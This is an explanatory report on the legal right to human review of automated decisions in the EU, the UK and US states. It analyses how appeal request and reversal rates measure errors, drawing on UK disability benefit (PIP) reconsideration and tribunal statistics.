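# Who uses the right to human review of automated decisions, and whether it holds up at scale

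## What a right to human review gives a person

A right to human review lets a person who has received an automated decision ask for a human to look at their case again. Legislators attach it to important decisions, such as refusing a loan, stopping a benefit or closing an account. The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018. In practice, the right concerns the *adverse decision*, one that refuses, reduces or removes something the person wanted. Such *review on request* happens only if the affected person asks for it, and most doubts about whether the right can serve as oversight stem from that condition.

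### From a refusal to a reviewer

Suppose a woman in Leeds applies online for a loan and the lender's software rejects her within seconds, without anyone at the lender seeing the application. Her rights come from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. The lender must give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain "human intervention" and contest the result.

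She knows she was refused, but she may not know that software made the decision, and so may not know that she can ask for human review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that people are not always aware that they are subject to automated decisions. The British Act requires the lender to inform her but does not specify when or how, though ministers may do so later by regulation.

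The four articles set no deadline for requesting a review. Older appeal systems usually set one. A benefits claimant in Britain normally has one month to seek a reconsideration, and an American turned down by the Social Security Administration has 60 days to appeal. A loan applicant has less time in practice, because she needs the money now and can quickly apply to another lender online.

She can ask by phone or in writing, usually for free. The lender then has a month to reply, and up to two more if it needs them, according to *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO wrote this guidance for the old rules and is reviewing it, so the details may change. An employee of the lender reopens the file. This is *internal review*, review by the organisation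 that made the decision. The new articles don't require the employee to be senior, specially trained or independent of the team that runs the scoring software.

If the refusal stands, her next step is to complain, again to the lender, under a statutory complaints regime that began on 19 June 2026, as the law firm Travers Smith notes in *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. *External review*, by a body outside the organisation, comes only after that. She can go to the ICO or to court, and the ICO strongly advises taking legal advice before choosing court. The ICO will consider whether the lender respected her data rights, not whether she should have had the loan. For a review closer to the second question, she would need the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about unfair treatment by lenders under a separate procedure with its own time limits.

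People can drop out at each of these points. Some never learn that the decision was automated. Others know but assume it was correct, or borrow elsewhere at a worse rate. Some take the lender's two-line confirmation as final. People who reach the external stage probably have more time, better paperwork or more persistence than the average refused applicant, and may or may not have been treated worse.

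### What sets the right off

The laws now in force grant similar rights but differ a good deal in when they apply. Some apply only when no human took part in the decision, while others apply whenever a machine's output influenced it. Still others cover a type of decision, whether a person or a machine made it.

GDPR Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by EU or national law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) creates a right to human review. The organisation must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to state a view, and a way to contest the decision. These minimum requirements do not apply directly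 where a statute authorises the decision. The statute must contain "suitable measures", but a legislature could in principle choose measures other than a human reviewer. This gap matters most for public bodies, which often act under statutory powers.

Britain kept the test for which automated decisions are covered but loosened the restrictions on making them. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Restrictions remain where the decision draws on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, or where the organisation relies on a new legal ground called recognised legitimate interests. Otherwise, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it offers safeguards such as human review on request. For most private-sector decisions in Britain, that review is now the main protection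 rather than a backup to the ban.

The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would rewrite parts of several digital laws. It would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation *may* make them. An organisation could also call automation necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member governments seem to have had similar doubts. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise text apparently dropped the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU (2026), where the governments negotiate, again worded the article as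 a right in a later draft dated 27 May 2026. That draft kept the rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision. Its preamble still appears to include the Commission's point about contracts.

None of this is law yet, so the original Article 22 still applies in December 2026. The Council of the EU announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has a position too, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). A separate omnibus on the AI Act has passed. Its main effect here, Rijo reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), is to delay duties on high-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those duties include human oversight of the system while it runs, which a person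 does not have to request.

California's privacy regulations also cover automated decision-making only where technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it. Consumers have a basic right to opt out, but, unusually, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Companies choosing between the two will presumably consider which one fewer people would use.

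In Colorado, the right to human review depends on how much an automated output influenced the decision, and it applies even if a human signed off the decision. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a narrower law to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions on jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential public services in which an automated output was more than a minor factor and affected the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the organisation must describe the decision and the software's part in it, and explain how to ask for review. The bill is also more specific than European law about the reviewer, who must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, know the main factors behind the output,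 and "not default to the system output".

The organisation owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and individuals cannot sue under the law. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to issue rules on what the section requires in practice. The duties start on the same day, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

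The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who get work through ride-hailing, delivery and similar apps, applies to a similarly wide range of decisions, including those that an automated system has only *supported*. A courier can ask for an explanation and then for a review, and the platform must answer the review request within two weeks. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it has no track record.

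Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to an online platform when it removes a post, restricts its visibility or suspends an account, whether a moderator or a classifier made the decision. Complaints are free, and users have at least six months to make one. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified external settlement body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Small platforms are exempt.

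Statutory appeals work the same way. A person who loses a disability benefit, a health insurance claim or, in many cases, a visa application can often appeal without having to prove anything about software, under rules that predate machine learning by decades.

### The "solely automated" threshold

Under the GDPR and the British Act, a person's rights depend largely on whether a human took part in the decision, and lenders rarely make that easy to see. In the leading case, from Germany, a lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit reference agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It also argued that it only sold information to lenders, who made the decisions.

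The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges mainly wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to question a lender that did not know how the score was calculated, while the agency that did know would not have to explain it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

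The SCHUFA ruling made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work in two and putting a human at the end, though how much harder is less clear. The test is whether a lender "draws strongly" on the score, which is a matter of degree, and an applicant can hardly know how strongly the lender relied on it. The ruling also treats the credit agency as the one making the decision, and a human reviewer there can check the score but cannot grant a loan.

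A simpler way for the lender in Leeds to avoid the right would be to have an employee click "confirm" on each refusal, spending a few seconds on each. If that counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated and the applicant loses the right to intervention, although nobody has thought about her case. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines from 2018, which require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The British Act similarly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful. The Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions fall outside the rules if a human merely has the opportunity to accept, reject or influence them.

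Even when an organisation acts in good faith, its staff may defer to the system. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool, according to the EDPS. The EDPS calls such arrangements "quasi-automation" and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were deciding alone. It offers this as advice on good practice, expressly not as legal interpretation. The organisation itself first judges whether its clerk's involvement is meaningful, and a person who is told that a human decided has little means of checking.

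Colorado's trigger avoids most of this argument but covers far more decisions, which may be why the state's legislature weakened the duty to review.

### Other ways to involve a human

Review on request differs from two other arrangements also called human oversight. In one, a human approves every decision before it takes effect. In the other, an organisation or regulator audits a sample of decisions afterwards. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 applications in a month. An approver sees all 10,000 and can stop a wrong refusal before the applicant hears of it, but the cost grows with every application, and the approver may not be able to give each one enough attention. An auditor might check 300 at random, correct few of them, and get a fair estimate of how often the software is wrong. A reviewer who works on request sees perhaps the 100 that people contested. The reviewer can do a great deal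 for those applicants, but has no sound basis for judging the other 9,900 refusals or the loans the lender should not have granted.

The British Act contains one example of a review that needs no request. Police and other law enforcement bodies may withhold the usual information and safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. Parliament evidently saw that people cannot contest a decision they do not know about, but it required review without a request only where the information is deliberately withheld.

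### When review on request would work as oversight

For human review to correct a system's errors at scale, four conditions would have to hold. People must learn of the decision and of their right to contest it. A reasonable number of those the system has treated wrongly must ask for a review. Reviewers must have the power to disagree with the system and use it when the system is wrong. Finally, reversals must lead the organisation to change the system, so that the next person in the same circumstances gets the right decision without asking for a review.

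The first three conditions multiply, so the share of wrong decisions that get corrected depends on how many people understand that they can object, how many of those do so, and how often reviewers then correct the decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants. If 700 of them understand that they can object, 70 of those do so, and reviewers correct 60 of the 70 decisions, the reviewers have done their job well, but 940 people still have no loan. Better reviewers could help at most ten more people, while doubling the number who object would help about sixty more.

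The low rate of requests for review would matter much less if the fourth condition were met. For example, those 60 reversals might show that the software misread the income of self-employed people, and the lender might then fix the fault and reopen its earlier refusals. But most of the laws above require a remedy only in the individual case. GDPR Article 22(3) entitles a person to contest the decision, and the organisation can correct that decision without changing the model. The Platform Work Directive is an exception. When a decision is found to have infringed a worker's rights, the platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if appropriate by modifying the system or ceasing to use it.

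There is little evidence on whether the four conditions hold for Article 22 itself. The GDPR does not require organisations to publish how many people ask for human intervention or what happens when they do, and few public counts exist. Benefit agencies, tribunals, insurance regulators and immigration authorities have counted appeals for years, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report complaints and reversals. Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from those systems. In many of them a human made the original decision, with or without software. This limits what the evidence can show about how reviewers treat a machine's output, though it is probably less of a problem for judging whether people will challenge a refusal they have just received.

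## How to read request rates and reversal rates

Published appeal figures usually show how many people asked for a review and how many of them won, and both numbers are easy to misread. In March 2025 a British minister told Parliament that tribunals were overturning 67% of appealed decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. The same written answer, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2025), also reported that tribunals had overturned 3% of initial decisions over five years. The 67% covers only claimants who took their case as far as a tribunal hearing, about 4% of the total, so it doesn't show that the department gets most claims wrong. Nor does the 3% show that the department gets nearly all claims right, because it is a share of all decisions, including those that gave claimants what they wanted, and leaves out every mistake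 that nobody appealed.

### How the rates fit together

The following notation applies whether an official or software made the decision. Let *e* be the share of adverse decisions that are wrong. For now, "wrong" means that a careful reviewer with the same file, applying the rules correctly, would have decided for the person. Let a_w be the share of people with wrong decisions who ask for a review, and a_r the share of people with right decisions who ask. Let r_w be the chance that a reviewer reverses a wrong decision, and r_r the chance that a reviewer reverses a right one.

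Wrong decisions that people contest make up e·a_w of all adverse decisions, and right decisions that people contest make up (1 − e)·a_r. Adding the two gives the *request rate*, the share of adverse decisions for which someone requests a review:

request rate = e·a_w + (1 − e)·a_r

Reviewers reverse a fraction r_w of the first group and r_r of the second. Dividing those reversals by the number of requests gives the *reversal rate*:

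reversal rate = [e·a_w·r_w + (1 − e)·a_r·r_r] / request rate

The *correction rate* is the share of all wrong adverse decisions that review puts right. For that to happen the person has to ask and the reviewer has to agree, so:

correction rate = a_w·r_w

The lender in the previous section corrected 60 of its 1,000 wrong refusals, a correction rate of 6%. The correction rate matters most for oversight, but nobody can calculate it from the published counts alone.

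### One set of figures, two very different systems

Suppose an organisation makes 1,000,000 adverse decisions in a year. People contest 65,000 of them and reviewers reverse 20,500, so the request rate is 6.5% and the reversal rate is 31.5%. Suppose also that r_w is 80% and r_r is 10%, although an outsider would not normally know these two values.

If all 65,000 contested decisions had been right, reviewers would have reversed 10% of them, or 6,500. They reversed 14,000 more than that. Reviewers reverse 80% of wrong decisions, so each wrong decision raises the expected number of reversals by 0.7 compared with a right one. The contested decisions must therefore include 14,000 / 0.7 = 20,000 wrong ones and 45,000 right ones.

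That is as far as the counts go. The 20,000 are 2% of all adverse decisions, so e·a_w = 2%, but many pairs of numbers multiply to 2%. Two of them look like this:

| | If 100,000 decisions are wrong | If 300,000 decisions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adverse decisions that are wrong (e) | 10% | 30% |
| Request rate for wrong decisions (a_w) | 20% | about 6.7% |
| Request rate for right decisions (a_r) | 5% | about 6.4% |
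| Requests | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Reversals | 20,500 | 20,500 |
| Correction rate | 16% | about 5.3% |
| Wrong decisions that nobody contests | 80,000 | 280,000 |

An annual report would look identical in both cases. The same counts are consistent with any error rate from 2%, if everyone with a wrong decision asks for a review, to 95.5%, if everyone with a right decision asks and hardly anyone else does.

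The upper end of that range is far-fetched, because people usually have some idea of whether they have been wronged. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, based the economic case for appeals on this. Litigants have information about errors in their own cases, so a legal system can find errors cheaply by letting the losers choose which cases to appeal. If people with wrong decisions ask for review at least as often as people with correct ones, wrong decisions must be at least as common among contested cases as among all cases. In the example, *e* would then be at most 20,000 / 65,000, or about 31%.

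The 300,000 column is therefore close to the cap, and the people in it can barely tell a wrong decision from a right one. This seems plausible when software refuses someone without giving a usable reason. The cap also depends on reviewers being good at catching wrong decisions. If they caught only 40% of them, the same 20,500 reversals would imply about 46,700 wrong decisions among those they reviewed, and the cap would rise to 72%.

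To tell the two columns apart, somebody has to check a random sample of uncontested decisions. In a sample of 1,000, a checker would expect to find about 86 wrong decisions in the first case and 299 in the second, a difference far too large to be chance. American states already audit random samples of denied unemployment claims every week, and the U.S. Department of Labor uses the results to estimate an "improper denial rate", which is close to *e*. The error rate in a random sample can be far from the reversal rate on appeal. Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of America's public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed in 2014–16, while 13% of a random sample of June 2019 refusals to approve care in advance met the coverage rules, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage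 Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022).

### What the number of reversals can prove

Appeal counts can still give a minimum for the number of errors. Each genuine reversal is a mistake that the organisation has admitted, so the true number of mistakes cannot be lower than the number of genuine reversals. This holds even though the people who appeal are unrepresentative, but the minimum will be low if few people appeal. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) make this argument about social media platforms in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. The paper is theoretical and uses no platform data, and all three work at Meta, which has an interest in how regulators read such figures.

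In the example, 4,500 of the 20,500 reversals overturned correct decisions. The other 16,000 corrected real errors, so at least 1.6% of adverse decisions were wrong. If the organisation had promised in advance to keep errors below 1%, these counts would show that it broke the promise. It could dispute this only by showing that more than half of its reversals did not correct a real error. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing that break-even share with any such finding, so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

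A low number of reversals does not show that an organisation makes few mistakes, because people may not have appealed or reviewers may have rejected their appeals. An organisation can reduce the number by granting fewer appeals, which also raises its reported accuracy if it defines accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody has overturned. By that measure, the organisation in the example is 97.95% accurate whether it made 100,000 mistakes or 300,000. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, does not define accuracy, so a platform could use this measure.

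### Which disputes people fight

Legal scholars had the same difficulty when they tried to learn about the law from court verdicts. Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that cases that reach trial differ systematically from those that settle, and that this distorts plaintiffs' win rate.

Their model places every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's behaviour fell short of the legal standard. The standard itself is a point on the line, and the plaintiff wins every case on the far side of it. Both sides know where the standard lies, but each can only estimate where their own case falls. They go to trial when

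P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

Here P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. A case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by enough to outweigh the extra cost of a trial. Otherwise some settlement would leave both sides better off, and the model assumes they find it.

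Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, show with numbers why this favours close calls. A plaintiff who thinks her case lies exactly on the standard gives herself a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate of the case is one standard deviation less favourable to her would put that chance at 16%. If a trial costs an extra fifth of the sum in dispute, this gap of 34 percentage points is large enough that they will go to trial. In a much weaker case, where the plaintiff's own estimate is two standard deviations below the standard, she gives herself about a 2% chance and the defendant gives her 0.1%. They disagree about the facts by as much as before, but their forecasts differ by only about two percentage points, so they settle.

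As the two parties get better at predicting outcomes, they disagree only about the cases closest to the legal standard. About half of those cases fall on each side of it, so plaintiffs win about 50% of trials if both parties have the same amount at stake. This holds whether the law is strict or lax, and whether most of the original claims were strong or hopeless. If defendants have more to lose than plaintiffs have to gain, plaintiffs win fewer than half of trials, and in the opposite case they win more than half. Priest and Klein concluded that one cannot infer much about the law or the underlying disputes from win rates.

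Later work has cast doubt on the 50% prediction. It strictly holds only in the limit, as the parties' prediction errors approach zero and trials disappear. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to that limit because only 1% of cases went to trial, which they took to mean that 99% settled. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and say that in other countries it is often 20% or lower. Nearly all the studies that looked for a 50% win rate failed to find one, although some ignored differences in what the parties had at stake. *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes* (Siegelman and Waldfogel, 1999) tested the model more fairly by estimating the parties' uncertainty and stakes as well as the legal standard, and found that the model fitted four of six types of case.

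Another objection is that one side often knows more than the other. A surgeon, for example, probably knows better than the patient whether the operation was careless. Surgeons who expect to lose will tend to settle, so those who go to trial will have stronger defences, and the better-informed side will win more than its share of trials. In models of this kind, the win rate can take any value, depending on the mix of cases.

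The evidence is much stronger for the broader claim that contested cases are not a random sample. In a study of American malpractice claims, experts read the files of both settled and tried cases. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not, so judging doctors by trial verdicts alone would overrate them. The effect is not always this large. In a study of New York injury lawyers' confidential records, average settlements were almost the same as average trial awards once the researchers allowed for the chance of losing.

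An applicant refused by a lender's software decides alone whether to ask for a review, without bargaining with the lender first, so there is no particular reason to expect reversal rates near 50%. But the organisation often influences which cases reach an outside body, because it can concede some of them first. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 400 of them are in the right. If the organisation concedes nothing, a tribunal that always gets the answer right will reverse 40% of the decisions. If the organisation first concedes 300 of the 400 cases, the tribunal will hear 700 and reverse 100, or about 14%, even though the original decisions were just as bad.

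A change in the win rate can probably reveal a change in the quality of cases, although Priest and Klein doubted that win rates could tell us anything. Klerman and Lee cite a study of American employment discrimination suits in which plaintiffs won less often during recessions, when people who cannot find new work have more reason to sue over a weak claim. If errors in the 100,000 column doubled while people and reviewers behaved as before, the request rate would rise from 6.5% to 8% and the reversal rate from 31.5% to 45%. A jump like that just after a software update deserves an investigation, even though the level of either rate doesn't show how many decisions are wrong. The jump could still have an innocent cause, such as a campaign that got more people to appeal.

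### Reversals without an error

So far we have set r_r, the chance that a reviewer reverses a right decision, at 10%. Such reversals can have several different causes, and some reflect better on the original decision than others.

The most common reason is probably new evidence. *Personal Independence Payment* (2024), from the Department for Work and Pensions, gives the main reasons British officials recorded for tribunals overturning PIP decisions. In 2015, the main reason was what claimants said at the hearing in 67% of overturned decisions and new documents in another 9%. The tribunal had reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts in only 13%. By the first nine months of 2023, that share had risen to 56%, while spoken evidence had fallen to 37% and documents to 1%. The department records only one reason per appeal and warns that the data should be treated with caution.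 Better evidence-gathering before the hearing or different recording habits might explain part of the change.

Whether new evidence reveals a mistake depends on what counts as a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues treat a review with new evidence as a new decision and leave it out of their count. That makes sense for testing whether a classifier applied its rules correctly to a given post, but it is too generous to an organisation that never asked the right question. The National Employment Law Project's *A State of Improper Denial* (2025), a guide from an American workers' rights group, says some unemployment claims are wrongly denied because claimants are confused by the questions on application forms. Software that has only the answers on the form can apply the rules correctly to such a claim and still refuse someone who qualifies.

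Reviewers may also disagree with a decision that was reasonable. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) reports a survey of people who sit on school admission appeal panels, most of whom said their panels were often but not always unanimous. They attributed some successful appeals to plain errors, such as misapplied admission criteria, and others to matters of judgement, such as whether a refusal would harm the child more than an extra pupil would harm the school. A family's circumstances may also have changed since the refusal, so the first decision could have been right when it was made. The department's category of "a different conclusion on substantially the same facts" must contain both errors and reasonable disagreements, and the totals don't show how many there are of each.

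Organisations also give in to save money. A company that would spend £200 of staff time defending a £40 charge may refund it without checking whether the charge was right. An organisation that misses a deadline or never sends in its file can lose by default, without anyone judging the decision, as happens in some disputes with online platforms. Some schemes also count a decision as upheld when they turned the person away for applying late.

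An upheld decision may still be wrong. In the worked example, reviewers confirmed 4,000 wrong decisions. The number could be far higher where reviewers use the same rulebook and training as the system they check, because they would tend to repeat its mistakes. The resulting low reversal rate would make the system look accurate.

### Figures to ask for

Anyone assessing a review scheme should ask for these figures, in this order:

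1. **Adverse decisions** in a stated period, and how many of them people had a right to contest. The total number of decisions is a poor substitute, because approvals dilute every rate that follows.
2. **Requests for review** of those same decisions, whenever the requests arrive. If an organisation divides this year's reversals by this year's decisions, it mixes in reversals of older decisions, and the rate can rise or fall merely because the workload changed.
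3. **Completed reviews**, with separate counts of requests that people withdrew, that the organisation rejected as late or incomplete, and that are still waiting. Suppose reviewers have finished 30,000 of the 65,000 cases in the example and reversed 15,000. The reversal rate so far is 50%, but if they took the easy cases first it could still end at 31.5%.
4. **Reversals by reason**, separating at least errors on the original evidence, new evidence, differences of judgement, concessions to save cost and procedural defaults.
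5. **Time taken** from request to outcome, including the slowest cases as well as the typical one. A loan or an operation approved after five months may be of no use, although it counts as a reversal like any other.
6. **All of the above by group**, such as age, disability, first language or region, as far as the organisation can lawfully collect the data. Reviewers might reverse 30% of requests from each of two groups, which looks fair. But if 9% of one group ask for a review and 3% of the other, the first gets three times as many reversals per refusal, and it may not have had more wrong decisions to begin with.

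## Disability and welfare benefits

Britain's Personal Independence Payment comes closer than most schemes to providing the figures just listed. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit in England and Wales, links review requests and appeals to the original decisions, so one can follow a batch of decisions to the tribunal.

People make these decisions. The claimant fills in a form about how their condition affects them, a health professional working for a contractor usually assesses the claimant, and a DWP case manager decides whether to award anything and at what rate. The figures therefore show how people react to a refusal and how an organisation handles their objections, but not how readily a reviewer would overrule a machine.

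A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask for a *mandatory reconsideration*, an internal review by another DWP official. They can then appeal to a tribunal, which is independent of the department. If DWP changes the decision in the claimant's favour after they appeal but before the hearing, the appeal "lapses" and the tribunal never hears it.

### From decision to tribunal

Between January 2021 and December 2025, DWP made 3.6 million initial decisions and 2.6 million decisions about people who already had an award, all after an assessment. The table shows the department's percentages as numbers per 1,000 decisions, counting reviews and appeals up to March 2026.

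| Per 1,000 decisions (approximate) | Initial decisions | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant ends up with no award | 460 | 70 |
| Requests for reconsideration | 200 | 115 |
| DWP changes the award at reconsideration | 32 | 32 |
| Appeals to the tribunal | 70 | 40 |
| DWP concedes before the hearing | 13 | 18 |
| Tribunal overturns the decision at a hearing | 30 | 10 |

DWP changed the award in 16% of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions. Claimants appealed after 34% of these reconsiderations. DWP conceded 19% of those appeals, and tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they ruled on at a hearing. Of all initial decisions, claimants appealed 7% and tribunals overturned 3%.

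The three routes to correction together account for about 75 changed decisions per 1,000 (32 + 13 + 30). That is roughly 270,000 decisions over five years, two and a half times as many as tribunals overturned. The total is approximate, partly because the published 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, which alone moves the total by five per 1,000 in either direction. Some claimants are counted twice because they got a small increase at reconsideration, appealed for more and won. Others are not yet counted because their cases were still open in March 2026. DWP's figure for reconsiderations covers any change to an award, so it may include a few reductions.

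All these shares include people who got everything they asked for. DWP doesn't publish the number of adverse decisions, which here include awards at a lower rate than the claimant wanted, but the table can be used to work out a range for the request rate among people who received one. The rate is between 20%, if every decision was adverse, and 43% (200 in 460), if only the refusals were. So more than half of the people with an adverse decision did not ask for a reconsideration, even though the request is free and the benefit can be worth thousands of pounds a year. A refused loan or a blocked account usually matters less to the person, so I expect fewer requests there.

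Many people who object to a decision don't appeal when reconsideration leaves it unchanged. About half of completed reconsiderations, more than 300,000, ended with no change and no appeal. The people who stopped there probably had weaker cases than those who appealed, but if they had all appealed and even a quarter had won, tribunals would have overturned nearly twice as many decisions.

### Why reconsideration changes so little

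The tribunal reverses decisions at four times the rate DWP does, even though DWP reviews them first and might be expected to correct its obvious mistakes, leaving the tribunal with the less clear-cut cases. Part of the gap must be a selection effect, because people who go on to appeal probably have better cases. Tribunals also hear from claimants directly, and for years the main recorded reason for overturning a decision was what claimants said at the hearing.

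A change of practice in 2019 suggests that the reviewer's effort matters too. DWP staff began contacting claimants during reconsideration, where appropriate, to collect more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January 2019 to 39% that December. There was no comparison group, but the original decisions are unlikely to have got that much worse in eleven months. The share fell back between mid-2021 and mid-2022 and stood at 26% in the three months to April 2026.

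The advice charity Citizens Advice has urged the government to reform reconsideration so that it corrects more wrong decisions earlier, and to make decision-makers rely less on assessment reports. The two proposals are linked, because an official who rereads the same report without speaking to the claimant has little reason to reach a different answer. The same would be true of a reviewer who had only a model's score and the data behind it.

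DWP appears to change refusals more often when they involved no assessment. Of all PIP reconsiderations in the five years to April 2026, with or without an assessment, 28% led to a change. Subtracting the assessed cases suggests that DWP changed nearly half of the rest, although the estimate is crude and the two sets of figures cover slightly different periods. In many of these cases, the claimant probably did not return the form in time. DWP calls the result an "automatic disallowance", a term that describes a rule and does not necessarily mean that software issues the refusal. Still, it is the closest PIP comes to a decision by rule alone, and a reviewer can presumably correct it quite easily once the form arrives.

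### People who already had an award

DWP re-examines awards at set intervals and when a claimant reports a change in their condition. Tribunals overturn 80% of the review decisions that reach a hearing, but the overturned decisions make up only 1% of all the award reviews in the table. Most award reviews leave the claimant with nothing to contest. Over the five years to April 2026, 78% of planned reviews kept the award the same or raised it.

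The contested decisions are often changed at every stage. DWP changed the award in 28% of completed reconsiderations and conceded 45% of appeals before a hearing, compared with 16% and 19% for initial decisions. The tribunal still reversed 80% of the decisions left to it, although conceding the strongest cases should lower that rate. Across the three routes, about half of all requests for reconsideration eventually led to a change, compared with fewer than 40% for initial decisions. People who lose an award have qualified for it before, so they may have better records and be surer that the new decision is wrong.

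The share of appeals against award reviews that the department conceded fell from 60% for decisions made in 2020–21 to 45% for those made in 2024–25. For appeals against initial decisions, it fell from 37% to 17%. A claimant with a good case is therefore more likely to have to wait for a hearing to have it accepted.

The government has now committed to cutting unnecessary award reviews for people whose conditions are lifelong, progressive or unlikely to improve, according to DWP's *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a summary of the first full review of the benefit. This would protect people who would never have appealed a wrong decision, because they would not receive one. An appeal normally changes one person's award, but a 2019 Supreme Court judgment led to a mass re-examination of past claims, which *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) covers.

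### Staff numbers and waiting times

The wait for a reconsideration depends heavily on how many officials DWP assigns to the work. The median was 39 days in January 2021, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* by the law reform charity JUSTICE. DWP had expected to clear its backlog in March 2025 but received more requests than it had planned for, the minister Stephen Timms said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). *Personal Independence Payment statistics to July 2025* (2025) reports that claimants made 70,000 requests in the three months to July and officials cleared 63,000. The median wait rose from 61 days in April to 87 in October.

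DWP then recruited more decision-makers. In the three months to January 2026, officials cleared 75,000 reconsiderations and received 64,000 new requests. In the following three months, they cleared 91,000 and received 74,000. The median wait for new claims fell to 79 days in January and 43 in April. Falling demand cannot explain the second drop, because requests rose. Timms told Parliament in May that the extra staff had made a difference, but he was referring only to the fall to 79 days, because the April figure had not yet been published.

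In the three months to April, 26% of reconsiderations changed an award, close to the five-year average, so officials don't seem to have sped up by confirming a larger share of decisions.

Part of the queue moved to the tribunal. DWP cleared about 27,000 more reconsiderations in that quarter than a year earlier. If a third of those claimants appealed, the tribunal would receive about 9,000 extra PIP appeals. It received roughly that many more from April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2025, judging by the percentages in *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The figures match this closely partly by luck, because the one-third rate covers only assessed cases and other factors may have increased appeals. Across all benefits, the tribunal received 46,000 appeals in the quarter and closed 31,000. Its open cases rose by 63% in a year to 129,000, although that total may be about 5,000 too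 high. The average case was 37 weeks old when it closed.

A new PIP claimant who wins at a hearing can therefore wait more than a year after claiming: about 18 weeks for the first decision, six for the reconsideration and 37 for the appeal. These averages come from different groups of people, so the total is only a rough estimate. The claimant usually gets the missing money as a lump sum, at least when DWP changes the decision at reconsideration, as Timms explained in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). A refused borrower gets no comparable payment, but the claimant still has to meet the extra costs of a disability while waiting.

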